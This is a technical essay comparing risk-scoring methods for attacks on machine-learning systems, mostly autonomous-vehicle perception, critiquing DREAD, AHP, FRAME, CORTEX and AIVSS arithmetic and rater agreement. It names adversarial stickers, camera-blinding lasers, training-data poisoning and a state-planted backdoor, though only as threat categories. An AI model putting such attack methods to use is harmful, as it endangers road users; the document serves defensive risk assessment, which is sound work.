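DREAD is named after the five factors it averages: damage, reproducibility (how reliably an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users, and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find the weakness). Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, used it to rank 42 threats to autonomous vehicles. They gave "adversarial visual input", such as a pattern that makes a car read a stop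 sign as a speed sign, a 3 for damage and a 4 for everything else. The average is

(3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.8.

Six threats tie for the highest score in the assessment, including GPS spoofing, poisoning of the decision model and a breach of data stored in the cloud. A hijacked braking system scores only 3.4.

The data breach and the brake hijack each score 4 for both damage and affected users. One-point differences in reproducibility and exploitability cancel out, so the breach ranks higher only because the weakness behind it is supposedly easier to discover (4 against 2). Three of DREAD's five factors concern exposure, so exposure gets 60% of the weight in a plain average.

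The damage ratings do little to correct this, because 34 of the 42 threats have a 4. Stealing sensor data has a higher damage rating (4) than taking over the steering (3). Wong Paz and colleagues don't define the levels, so a reader can't tell what a 4 means. They also seem to have rated one attack twice. "Flooding the inner vehicle network" and "Denial of Service on CAN Bus" both describe flooding the car's internal network, but the first scores 3.0 and the second 3.8. The scores differ mainly because one entry has a 1 for affected users and the other has a 4. Perhaps one counts a single car and the other a whole model range.

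Three of the printed averages don't match their ratings. The largest error is in the row for a buffer overflow attack on the modem, where the printed score is 2.6 instead of 3.2.

### Weights from comparisons in pairs

DREAD weights every factor equally. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) gets the weights from experts, who compare two factors at a time and say which matters more and by how much.

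Suppose an expert thinks that the access an attack needs matters twice as much as the knowledge it needs, that knowledge matters three times as much as the success rate, and that access matters four times as much as the success rate.

| | Access | Knowledge | Success rate | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
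| Success rate | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

A common way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row (here, the cube root of the product of its three entries) and divide it by the sum of the means, which is 3.58.

The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, because the ratios of two and three imply a third ratio of six, but the expert gave four. AHP measures this with a consistency ratio, which is about 0.02 here and should stay below 0.1. If the expert had called access and success rate equally important, the ratio would be about 0.3, and the organisers would ask for new answers.

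AHP arranges factors in a hierarchy to reduce the number of pairwise comparisons. Comparing twelve factors directly takes 66 comparisons, but dividing them into three groups of four takes only 21, with 18 within the groups and three between them.

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, used AHP to score attacks on deployed models and the automated pipelines that retrain them. They asked eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity to compare factors in four categories: the attacker's access and knowledge, the complexity of the attack, its impact and its success rate. One question was whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor captures. The experts agreed strongly by the paper's own measure, and the final weights are averages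 across all eight.

The attacker's access and knowledge had the most weight, and impact and success rate had less. Bitton and colleagues call the result a severity score, but it mostly measures exposure. The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest to reach and sensor data easy to reach, which fits a car whose camera films whatever is at the roadside. Evasion attacks and model copying that need only the model's answers to queries scored highest.

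Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact because the attacker has to be able to write to the training set. That is a good reason for a company that trains on its own closed data, but a weaker one for a carmaker that learns from its fleet. In the "SHOP" sign scenario, the attacker corrupts the training data from the pavement without accessing the manufacturer's database. Poisoning's rank therefore depends largely on how easily the assessor thinks an attacker can alter the training data.

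### FRAME multiplies feasibility, success and impact

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, August 2025) presents a scheme for people who know their own system well but little about attacks on machine learning. The system's owner picks an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a three-part questionnaire. The first part describes the system, the second covers the attacker's opportunities, and the third covers the harm if the system gives wrong outputs, leaks data or slows down. Answers to the second and third parts become numbers from 0 to 1. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, and software carries out the remaining steps for each attack on a fixed list.

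1. **Feasibility.** The software multiplies the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, once for a digital version and once for a physical one. It takes the logarithm and rescales it so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
2. **Success rate.** It looks up the results of similar attacks in published papers and gives looser matches less weight.
3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by success rate for each version, then combines the two results as L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
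4. **Score.** It calculates S = 10 × L × I, where I is the impact.

With a digital likelihood of 0.4 and a physical one of 0.2, L is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. An impact of 0.9 then gives a score of about 4.7.

The paper's formula for impact, I, multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so a severity of 0.9 would give an impact of 0.1. According to the accompanying text, impact rises with severity, so the formula is probably missing a "1 −" in front of the product.

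The rescaling in the first step also makes an attack's likelihood depend on which other attacks are being rated. Suppose three attacks have feasibility products of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Rescaling gives them likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the third attack gets a likelihood of zero even though it is possible. FRAME adds a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If that constant is one in a million, including a fourth, impossible attack with a product of 0 changes the likelihoods of the first three to 1, 0.92 and 0.84.

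Adding an impossible attack to the list can reverse the order of two others. If the first succeeds 30% of the time, the second succeeds 50% of the time and both do equal harm, the first ranks higher on the original list (0.30 against 0.25), but the second ranks higher after the addition (0.46 against 0.30).

The published success rates are another weak point. A language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Even accurately extracted rates can overstate how well attacks work on commercial cars. The sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tested were far less successful on such cars than in the original papers.

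Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications: a model that scores product reviews for an online shop, a malware filter for email, traffic steering in a mobile network, image-quality ranking, beam control for satellite communication, and a classifier of product relevance. For the review model, the top-ranked attack, with a score of 5.984, was to submit many versions of a review and watch which ones the shop displayed prominently. Copying the model ranked fifth, with a score of 2.682.

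Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire and then said whether the attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most serious. They agreed in all six cases. Three experts on adversarial machine learning, working as a group, rated the overall accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average. Both groups saw FRAME's rankings before giving their own opinions, which makes agreement more likely. Comparing FRAME's rankings with ones the experts had made beforehand would have been a harder test. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring might catch an attacker who sends thousands.

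FRAME can also rescore an attack after the owner retrains the model to resist it. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, so a score of 6.0 and a rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes the attack's earlier success rate. If that rate was 60%, retraining has halved it, and halving the score to 3.0 would be more consistent.

### CORTEX starts from recorded incidents

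Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, also published in August 2025, sorted more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, into 29 groups. Some groups are attacks and others are faults such as biased decisions. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how often its incidents appear in the database, and an impact I from 1 to 5. A curve turns their product into a value between 0 and 1:

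U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25).

The final score adds five modifiers, also between 0 and 1, for the sensitivity of the context (C), the level of regulation (G), technical exposure (T), reach of the deployment (E) and risk left after safeguards (R):

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R.

Muhammad and colleagues worked this out for a general-purpose chatbot. These are some of the results.

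| Group | L | I | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 | 5 | 0.950 | 0.770 |
| Training data poisoning | 4 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial input attacks | 2 | 4 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
| Feedback loop abuse | 0 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.438 |

The modifiers have the same values for all 29 groups, so together they add 0.4375 to every score and leave the order unchanged. They also keep every score between 0.438 and 0.770, so no group can be placed in the scheme's lowest tier, which ends at 0.30, or its "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85.

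Poisoning ranks near the top here but ranked near the bottom in 2021. The eight experts considered what an attacker needs, whereas CORTEX counts reports. Counting is less subjective, but it gives an unreported attack a low likelihood however easy the attack is. Feedback loop abuse gets a likelihood of zero even though its group has three recorded incidents, enough to show that it can happen. That zero also cancels the group's impact rating of 4.

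For safety-critical use, the impact scale is the bigger problem. It assigns a 5 to physical harm, leaked personal data and regulatory breaches alike, so a fatal crash and a leaked list of phone numbers could get the same rating. The curve also flattens out at the top, contrary to the paper's claim that it makes the worst combinations escalate disproportionately. U goes up by 0.25 when L × I rises from 5 to 10, but by only 0.04 when L × I rises from 20 to 25.

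### AIVSS adds to a software score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, designed AIVSS for AI agents, which use a model to plan and then act through other software. Version 0.8 starts from the flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP's example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without anyone's approval.

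The assessor gives ten properties of the agent a 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to modify itself. If F is the sum and T a multiplier for how far exploitation has progressed, then

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M.

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M ranges from 0.67 to 1, depending on the safeguards in place. With F = 6, a demonstrated exploit and no credit for safeguards, the database flaw's score rises from 8.0 to 9.2.

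The agent's properties can add at most the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so they raise the scores of minor flaws more than those of serious ones. If every property is set to 1, the flaw is being actively exploited and no credit is given for safeguards, the final score is 10 whether the CVSS score was 2 or 9. The best possible safeguards lower a 10 only to 6.7, even if they block the attack completely.

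### What the arithmetic assumes

Adding ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although nobody has measured which spacing is right. In the vehicle assessment, blinding a LiDAR sensor (which measures distances with laser light) is rated 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, an average of 3.4. Misleading the path planner is rated 4, 4, 2, 4 and 2, an average of 3.2. If each level were instead ten times the one below, roughly as in ISO 26262's operational exposure scale, the four levels would stand for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The averages would then be 460 for the LiDAR attack and 604 for the planner attack, reversing their order.

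In AHP, experts state how much more one factor matters than another. This makes the spacing between factors explicit, but the method cannot verify their judgments. An expert who picks 3 may mean only "somewhat more" rather than three times as much. The consistency ratio measures whether an expert's judgments agree with each other, which they can do even when they are wrong.

Multiplication is easier to defend if every rating is a proportion, because a condition that holds in half of all cases halves the number of cases where the attack works. But FRAME's questionnaire answers are positions on a scale, and an owner who picks 0.5 hasn't counted how often the condition holds. The product also depends on how finely an expert divides the conditions. Splitting one condition with a score of 0.8 into two overlapping ones that each score 0.8 lowers their contribution to the product from 0.8 to 0.64,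 although the attack is no harder.

All these scores have more decimal places than their inputs justify. A DREAD average moves in steps of 0.2, so 3.6 and 3.8 differ by only one level on one factor. Muhammad and colleagues report a median of 0.7690 for discriminatory outcomes after recalculating the score with 1,000 random variations of the inputs. The standard deviations for the ten groups they tested this way were between 0.011 and 0.015, but the spread is that narrow because they assumed that likelihood and impact are accurate to within 10%. If an assessor gave adversarial inputs a likelihood of 3 instead of 2, the score would rise from 0.653 to 0.705, and the rating would change from "moderate" to "high".

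An average also lets high ratings offset a low one that rules the attack out. For example, a manufacturer might train a parking aid's model on data that no outsider could touch and then fix the model permanently in a chip, so that nobody can poison it any more. In DREAD, an assessor might still give a 4 to every factor except exploitability, which gets a 1. The average is 3.4, the same as for the hijacked brakes.

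FRAME avoids this because a condition that scores 0 makes the whole score 0. It also has rules for attacks that are impossible for other reasons. For example, if the system reveals only its final decision, FRAME sets the score to 0 for any attack that requires access to the model's confidence. Bitton and colleagues offer a different remedy in the paper that presents their weighted score. They extend MulVAL, a program that maps the routes an attacker could take through a network, so that it includes an attack on a model only when all the attack's preconditions hold.

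### Why designers accept these scores

The designers of these scores mostly argue that they are needed. Bitton and colleagues wanted a number that existing security tools could use, and found no method for producing one. Muhammad and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into broad categories and that NIST's risk framework has no scoring method, so an auditor can't use either to compare two weaknesses. The weights in their own method are adjustable, and anyone can trace a score back to its inputs. Shapira and colleagues accept a fixed formula because it gives system owners a ranked list without requiring them to hire specialists.

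OWASP discusses the arithmetic most openly. It warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and that users should not average them across findings. It also tells users to go by the severity band and ignore differences within a band, and it is developing a method based on decision trees to use alongside the scores. Yet the formula adds up ten ordinal ratings, so the bands have the same problem. OWASP gives 6.8 (medium) and 7.2 (high) as an example of a difference worth acting on. A flaw with a CVSS score of 3.2, a demonstrated exploit and no credit for safeguards scores 6.8 if F is 5.5. If the assessor then decides that the agent keeps some memory within a session, F rises to 6 and the score to 7.2.

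### Use in safety-critical systems

Of these five, only the DREAD assessment by Wong Paz and colleagues deals specifically with vehicles, and none of its factors measures injury separately from other damage. Bitton and colleagues modelled their production systems on machine-learning platforms at Uber and Google. FRAME is a general scheme, and none of its six test applications was a vehicle, an aircraft or a medical device. AIVSS lists insecure interaction with critical systems among its ten core risks, but its ten properties describe the agent and do not cover the people it could hurt.

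CORTEX's default weights are explicitly for applications that are not safety-critical, and weights for healthcare are still future work. The paper does suggest modifier values for a diagnostic assistant in a hospital. With the default weights, those values raise the score for adversarial input attacks from 0.653 to 0.778, or from "moderate" to "high". But they raise every other group's score by the same 0.125, so they don't help the hospital decide what to fix first.

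A team that wants a weighted score for a vehicle could still use parts of these schemes. It would be sensible to check first whether the attack is possible, as FRAME and MulVAL do, and then to weight only the exposure factors. Keeping severity out of the average prevents a data leak from ranking above a loss of braking just because the weakness behind it is easy to discover.

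## What published assessments of autonomous vehicles found

*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) is probably the broadest assessment of attacks on AI in vehicles. Grosse and Alahi reviewed more than 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and unauthorised copying of models, and introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity to judge what these attacks mean in practice.

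The published assessments mostly draw conclusions about the research itself. They call for more realistic tests and a better balance among the sensors, learning methods, attackers and attacks studied. They also identify areas that need more work, including attacks during training, the transfer of attacks between models, and tests of whole systems.

Each of these gaps makes a particular grade less reliable. If few people have tested whether patches transfer, an assessor can't tell whether a black-box patch attack is easy or nearly impossible. Without studies of training attacks, the feasibility of poisoning is largely a guess. Without tests of whole systems, the assessor has to assume how a wrong label would lead to a crash.

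Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that Grosse and Alahi measured exposure and severity for various driving tasks but did not perform a complete threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

### Safety and security ratings for the same weakness

Pavlitska and colleagues apply HARA and TARA in parallel to the networks that interpret camera images in cars at automation Level 3 or above. They start from five limitations of neural networks instead of a list of attacks. Networks perform poorly in unfamiliar scenes (lack of generalization), need a lot of computing power (efficiency) and produce outputs without explanations (explainability). They sometimes produce impossible results with high confidence, such as a pedestrian floating in the air (plausibility), and small changes to the input can alter their outputs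 (robustness).

Each limitation is analyzed as a cause of accidents in HARA and as an opening for an attacker in TARA. For example, slow perception is a hazard in HARA because the car may brake too late. In TARA, the threat is that an attacker uses flickering lights to slow perception further.

The TARA covers nine threat scenarios, of which these are six.

| Limitation | Threat scenario | Feasibility, with the stated reason | Risk |
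|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Explainability | Manipulated input causes an error that is hard to trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
| Plausibility | Attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
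| Robustness | Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| Robustness | Attacker uploads manipulated images into the training data | High: easy injection | High |

The sticker has a high impact because the car may drive into the vehicle it fails to detect. In this table, poisoning is more feasible than the sticker, but both are rated "high" risks, the top level used. The recommended treatments are adversarial training and better robustness to physical changes for the sticker, and monitoring the integrity of the dataset for poisoning.

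Each reason is a few words long, and some describe something other than feasibility. "Rare input" refers to how often an unfamiliar object appears by chance, which is closer to operational exposure, and an attacker can simply bring the object. "Traceability gap" concerns the difficulty of investigating an attack afterward rather than how hard the attack is to carry out. "Detectable if monitored" lowers the grade by assuming a monitor that a particular car may not have.

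"Easy injection" fairly describes uploading a picture to a public collection, but enough pictures must then pass filtering and labelling, enter the training set and change what the network learns. Pavlitska and colleagues list six assets and set aside three, including the model update and training pipeline, because network limitations don't affect them directly. They therefore treat poisoning as an attack on the network's behaviour. No remaining asset represents the pipeline that the poisoned images must pass through, which may be one reason the attack looks easy.

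The HARA has a similar problem with its assumptions. Adversarial inputs get a controllability grade of C3 because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, get a C2 because a driver might regain control. The two grades therefore assume different levels of automation. Assuming Level 4 throughout would raise the second grade to C3, which could make the ASIL one level stricter.

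Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their risk levels are subjective. They assigned the levels by their own judgement, without incident data or validation by several experts, to find weaknesses that deserve closer investigation. A short reason beside each level is useful for that purpose because the next team can see exactly where they disagree.

### Stickers below lasers

*SoK*, the review of attacks on vehicle cameras, rates 38 published attacks individually. It follows an image from the scene through the sensor and image preparation to the driving software. The ratings are split almost evenly among low, medium and high.

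| Where the attack takes effect | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Image sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image preparation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Driving software | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Four of the attacks in the physical scene use stickers or printed images. All four have a major or severe impact, but two have a risk value of 2 and two have a risk value of 3, largely because the attacker needs full or partial knowledge of the system. The three attacks in this group with a risk value of 5 use light. Two project images into the scene, and one points a laser at objects such as traffic lights. All three have a severe impact and require no knowledge of the system.

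Chakraborty and Chen ranked these kinds of attack in the opposite order from *SoK*, with patches near the top and projectors and lasers at the bottom. Their score counts price, stealth and ease of deployment. *SoK* has no factor for stealth, so it does not lower a laser attack's rating because a person aiming a laser across a junction is easy to see. It accounts for price only through the class of equipment, and it classes both the laser attack and one of the sticker attacks as "specialized".

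*SoK* ranks stickers and light differently mainly because of the attacker's knowledge, which depends on how each research team set up its experiment. Sticker attacks don't inherently require white-box access. In the earlier worked example, computing the patch on a public model instead of the manufacturer's network raised its feasibility from low to high. Stickers would probably have ranked much higher if more of the sticker papers had used public models.

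The way *SoK* combines the grades has little to do with the reversal. It gives impact I and feasibility F values from 1 to 4 and prints the formula

R = max(round(I × F / 16) × 5, 1).

Taken literally, this can only produce 1 or 5, because the fraction rounds to 0 or 1 before the multiplication. The published ratings include every level from 1 to 5, so the rounding presumably came last:

R = max(round(5 × I × F / 16), 1).

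With halves rounded up, this version of the formula matches the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 in 14 of 16 cells. The exceptions are severe impact with very low feasibility and moderate impact with low feasibility, where the formula gives 1 and the matrix gives 2. The review counts both values as low risk.

The impact grades are less standard. They cover safety, operation and "targeted accuracy", which is whether the attacker can control the result, but omit financial and privacy damage. Targeted accuracy measures the attacker's control more than the harm. For example, blinding a car's camera at motorway speed is dangerous even though the attacker can't choose what the car sees.

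Ratings of attacks on the driving software can depend on how much of the attack path they cover. Several of these attacks alter images already inside the car, so the attacker must first break into the vehicle's computers. *SoK* treats this as a limit on feasibility, mostly through the expertise required, but still gives one such attack a 4, with a window of opportunity listed as "remote". Another assessor could reasonably start the path at the break-in and give a lower rating.

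All 38 attacks start in the scene, in the connection behind the sensor, or in the software of a working vehicle. None starts at the training stage, so poisoning is not among them.

### Likelihood ratings from EU experts

Governments have to consider attackers who can influence a supplier as well as attackers who stand beside a road. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) is an EU-wide risk assessment written by representatives of the member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It accompanies the group's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which recommends ways to reduce risks from suppliers. The assessment is advisory.

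National experts identified 107 risks, then gave each one a category for impact and another for likelihood. Fourteen risks tied for the highest combination the experts assigned, critical impact and medium likelihood, and these became the "top risks". The group's method is an internal document, so outsiders can't look up what "medium" likelihood means.

Two of the top risks directly concern attacks on AI. In one, an attacker uses adversarial techniques to change how the automated driving system functions. In the other, which resembles a backdoor, a hostile country alters the system during training so that it misreads certain situations abroad or acts as a weapon at a chosen moment or on command.

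The evidence for the first risk consists of research demonstrations, including the stickers that misled sign classifiers in 2018, a roadside billboard that made a car's autopilot stop in the road in 2020 by flashing a road sign for a split second, and a 2025 attack from 110 metres away on the LiDAR sensors of a vehicle moving at 60 km/h. None of the demonstrations cited alongside these two risks involves tampering with training.

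According to the NIS Cooperation Group, nobody had recorded an attack directly targeting a vehicle's onboard AI, but the systems' complexity would make such an attack hard to prove or attribute. If investigators would struggle to recognise an attack, the absence of reports is only weak evidence of safety. A scheme that counts incident reports would give this risk a likelihood near zero, while the experts considered it plausible enough for a "medium" rating.

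The NIS Cooperation Group discusses attacks that use stickers or misleading signs under decision-making systems rather than sensors, because the camera works properly and the error happens in the software that interprets the image. The experts generally gave risks to sensors a lower impact or likelihood than risks to decision-making systems, so a reader who looks only at the section on sensors could conclude that attacks through the camera are a minor problem.

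Existing rules cover the two AI risks unequally. Before a new type of car goes on sale, a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity requires manufacturers to show that they can detect, prevent and monitor manipulation of sensor inputs. Changes made during training are much harder to assess. Manufacturers usually have legal and commercial reasons to make their systems work, but a government might force a supplier to act against those interests. The group recommends reducing the EU's dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for decision-making systems. Pavlitska and colleagues instead propose monitoring datasets, which would do little good if the hostile supplier also ran the monitoring.

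### Patch and poisoning ratings compared

These assessments and the earlier scoring schemes often seem to contradict each other about the same two attacks.

| Assessment | Patch or similar evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Medium feasibility, high risk | High feasibility, high risk |
| *SoK* | Risk 2 or 3 out of 5 | Not rated |
| NIS Cooperation Group | Critical impact, medium likelihood (all adversarial techniques) | Critical impact, medium likelihood (tampering by a hostile state) |
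| Chakraborty and Chen | 0.67, second of eight kinds | Not rated |
| Bitton and colleagues | Among the highest (evasion through queries) | Relatively low |
| Muhammad and colleagues (CORTEX) | 0.653, moderate | 0.756, high |
| Wong Paz and colleagues (DREAD) | 3.8, joint highest | 3.8, joint highest |

The ratings of poisoning differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about the attacker's access. Pavlitska and colleagues assume an attacker who can upload images to a training dataset, while the experts who supplied the weights for Bitton and colleagues considered one who needs permission to write to a company's training set.

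Attacks that use the same images can receive very different feasibility ratings, depending on how open the target's training data is. Suppose an attack takes an expert up to a month (4 points for time and 6 for expertise) and needs only standard equipment (0 points). If the target trains on an open image collection that anyone can add to, knowledge and opportunity add no points, and the total of 10 means high feasibility. If the manufacturer uses its own closed data, confidential knowledge adds 7 points and a difficult window of opportunity adds 10, so the total is 27 and feasibility is very low.

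A carmaker that trains on data from its fleet falls somewhere between "easy injection" and "write access required", and neither describes the attack path in the "SHOP" sign scenario well.

CORTEX's high rating for poisoning is based on incident counts and applies to a chatbot, so it does not show how well a particular carmaker protects its training data.

In the EU assessment, the hostile state may not need to get past any protection, because it can put pressure on the company that trains the model. That makes access much easier than in the closed-data example, but only for a few attackers. The likelihood rating also depends on whether such a state would want to attack, which a feasibility grade leaves out. A medium likelihood for a state and a high feasibility for someone who can upload data can therefore both be correct.

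The severity ratings also don't show how many vehicles an attack could affect. A sticker endangers the cars that encounter it, while a poisoned model can put a whole fleet at risk. The NIS Cooperation Group specifically mentions large-scale attacks, but it places both AI risks in its top impact category, so its ratings can't reflect this difference. Pavlitska and colleagues base their sticker rating on a potential crash and don't count the vehicles that a single attack could reach. A separate rating for fleet-wide harm would probably place poisoning above the sticker.

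The disagreement over patches is smaller than it looks. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the sticker's feasibility as medium because the attacker needs to get close, and they don't mention knowledge of the network. *SoK* counts that knowledge and usually rates feasibility as low. In the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 3 with low feasibility and 4 with medium feasibility. *SoK* calls a 3 medium risk and a 4 high risk, so a one-step difference in feasibility is enough to explain the different labels.

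The tie in the DREAD assessment is harder to interpret because Wong Paz and colleagues did not define their rating levels and rated most threats similarly.

The schemes measure different things, so averaging the columns would make no sense. A manufacturer can still use the table by picking the row whose assumptions are closest to its own situation. For a company that buys a finished perception system, the relevant row is the EU assessment's case of a coerced supplier. The upload scenario is more relevant to a company that adds public images to its training data, though that company would still need to find out how many manipulated images get through its checks.

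### Ratings based on attacks that worked

Most of the evidence behind these assessments comes from papers in which an attack succeeded. Researchers have less reason to write up a failed attack, and journals have less reason to publish it. If 50 teams tried to fool cars with a new kind of projector and only the five that succeeded published, a reviewer would find five successes and no failures, although the attack failed for 90% of the teams.

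The car tests by Wang and colleagues are valuable partly because they also report the many combinations of attack and car that failed.

Severity is also hard to grade because many papers report only an attack's effect on the model's output. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes the gap between causing a model error and causing a vehicle failure largely to neglected physical properties, such as limits on acceleration and braking, steering speed and sensor placement. An assessor who rates an attack as severe only because it hides a stop sign from the model is assuming values for those properties.

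The test equipment can be unrealistic too. *SoK* criticises studies that rely on simulations, smartphone cameras or semi-professional cameras. The choice of camera can change the result. In one experiment on the paper's own test bench, high dynamic range imaging, which captures very bright and very dark areas in the same picture, reduced the effect of an attack that blinds the camera with light. Car cameras often have this feature. One blinding attack in the review has a risk value of 4, partly because it needs only standard equipment and little skill, but that grade may be too high for a car with a camera that has this feature.

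Some of the 38 attacks did not come from vehicle research. The method for making three-dimensional adversarial objects had no specific connection to cars, and researchers in other fields developed two of the blinding attacks. Including these attacks is reasonable because an attacker can borrow a method from any field, but the assessor then has to judge the method's effect on a vehicle without a vehicle test.

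Published work also determines which attacks get a rating. Only four of the 38 attacks target image preparation, and all four have a medium risk. *SoK* attributes the lack of high and low ratings there to the small number of attacks, so the medium ratings don't show that this part of the camera is moderately safe. Similarly, the absence of poisoning from the review doesn't mean its risk is low, particularly since Grosse and Alahi list training-time attacks among the subjects that need more research.

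Chakraborty and Chen point out that even a convincing vehicle test doesn't establish that anyone will use the attack. Exposure ratings based on papers usually describe what the researchers needed, so they are useful for judging feasibility but are a poor guide to what a criminal would choose.

Published attacks are much better evidence for raising an exposure rating than for lowering one. If a team fools a production car from ten metres away with a cheap projector, an attacker needs no more than that to fool the same model of car in similar conditions. But an attack that took researchers six months and white-box access may be easier for someone else, who may find a quicker way or download the researchers' files.

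Records of failed attacks can support a low rating if they include which attacks the testers tried, how long they spent adapting them and whether they had access to the network's internals. If testers only spent an afternoon trying a sticker that someone else designed, their failure does very little to support a low rating. Manufacturers are best placed to produce these records because they have the cars and the networks. A public version would give outside reviewers the failed attempts that are missing from the research literature.

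## Whether assessors agree

Published assessments often rate the same attack differently because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Two people who apply the same scheme to the same attack can also disagree, in which case the rating depends partly on who assigned it.

### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different assessors give the same case the same rating. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one assessor gives the same rating when assessing an unchanged case again later. Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure, such as how hard an attack is.

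Assessors can all agree and still be wrong. For example, ten assessors who use the attack-vector approach and class a sticker as a physical attack will all rate its feasibility very low, even if the sticker fools the car every time. But if two teams rate the same attack path differently, at least one of them is wrong.

Reliability is much easier to test than validity because it requires only a second rating, either from another assessor or from the same one a few months later. Testing validity usually means carrying out the attack.

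### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that both assessors rate the same. This can be misleading when one rating is very common. Suppose two assessors rate 20 attacks as high or low, as follows.

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| First assessor: low | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

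They agree on 16 of 20 attacks, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each of them rates 80% of attacks high. If they handed out those ratings at random, they would both say "high" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "low" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375,

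where pₒ is observed agreement and pₑ is chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each assessor had rated only half the attacks high, the same 16 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60.

Twenty attacks are too few for a firm conclusion. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about −0.17 to 0.92. With 200 attacks and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.20 to 0.55.

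Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement alike, although confusing low with high is worse than confusing low with medium. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two assessors each rate 5 attacks low, 10 medium and 5 high, and agree on 14 of the 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.52 however far apart their ratings are on the other six. If a two-level gap counts twice as much as a one-level gap, weighted kappa is 0.60 when all six disagreements are one level apart and 0.20 when all six are between low and high. Some analysts square the gap, which changes these values to 0.70 and −0.20. Weighted kappa therefore requires a distance between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define, so a published value means little without its weights.

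### How 196 people used the same software score

Some of the best evidence on agreement comes from ordinary software security. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work, each of whom rated four software weaknesses with version 3.1. They focused on three metrics, out of eight, that experienced users had said often cause arguments: attack vector, user interaction, and scope (whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component).

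Two of the weaknesses involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click on a prepared link, while in the stored kind, the code sits on a web page and runs for everyone who opens it.

| Metric | Weakness | Ratings | Chance that two random participants agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Flaw in Google Chrome | about 70% network, 30% local | 58% |
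| Attack vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | about 60% local, 40% network | 52% |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 76% required, 24% none | 64% |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 58% required, 42% none | 51% |
| Scope | Five different weaknesses | about 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 52% |

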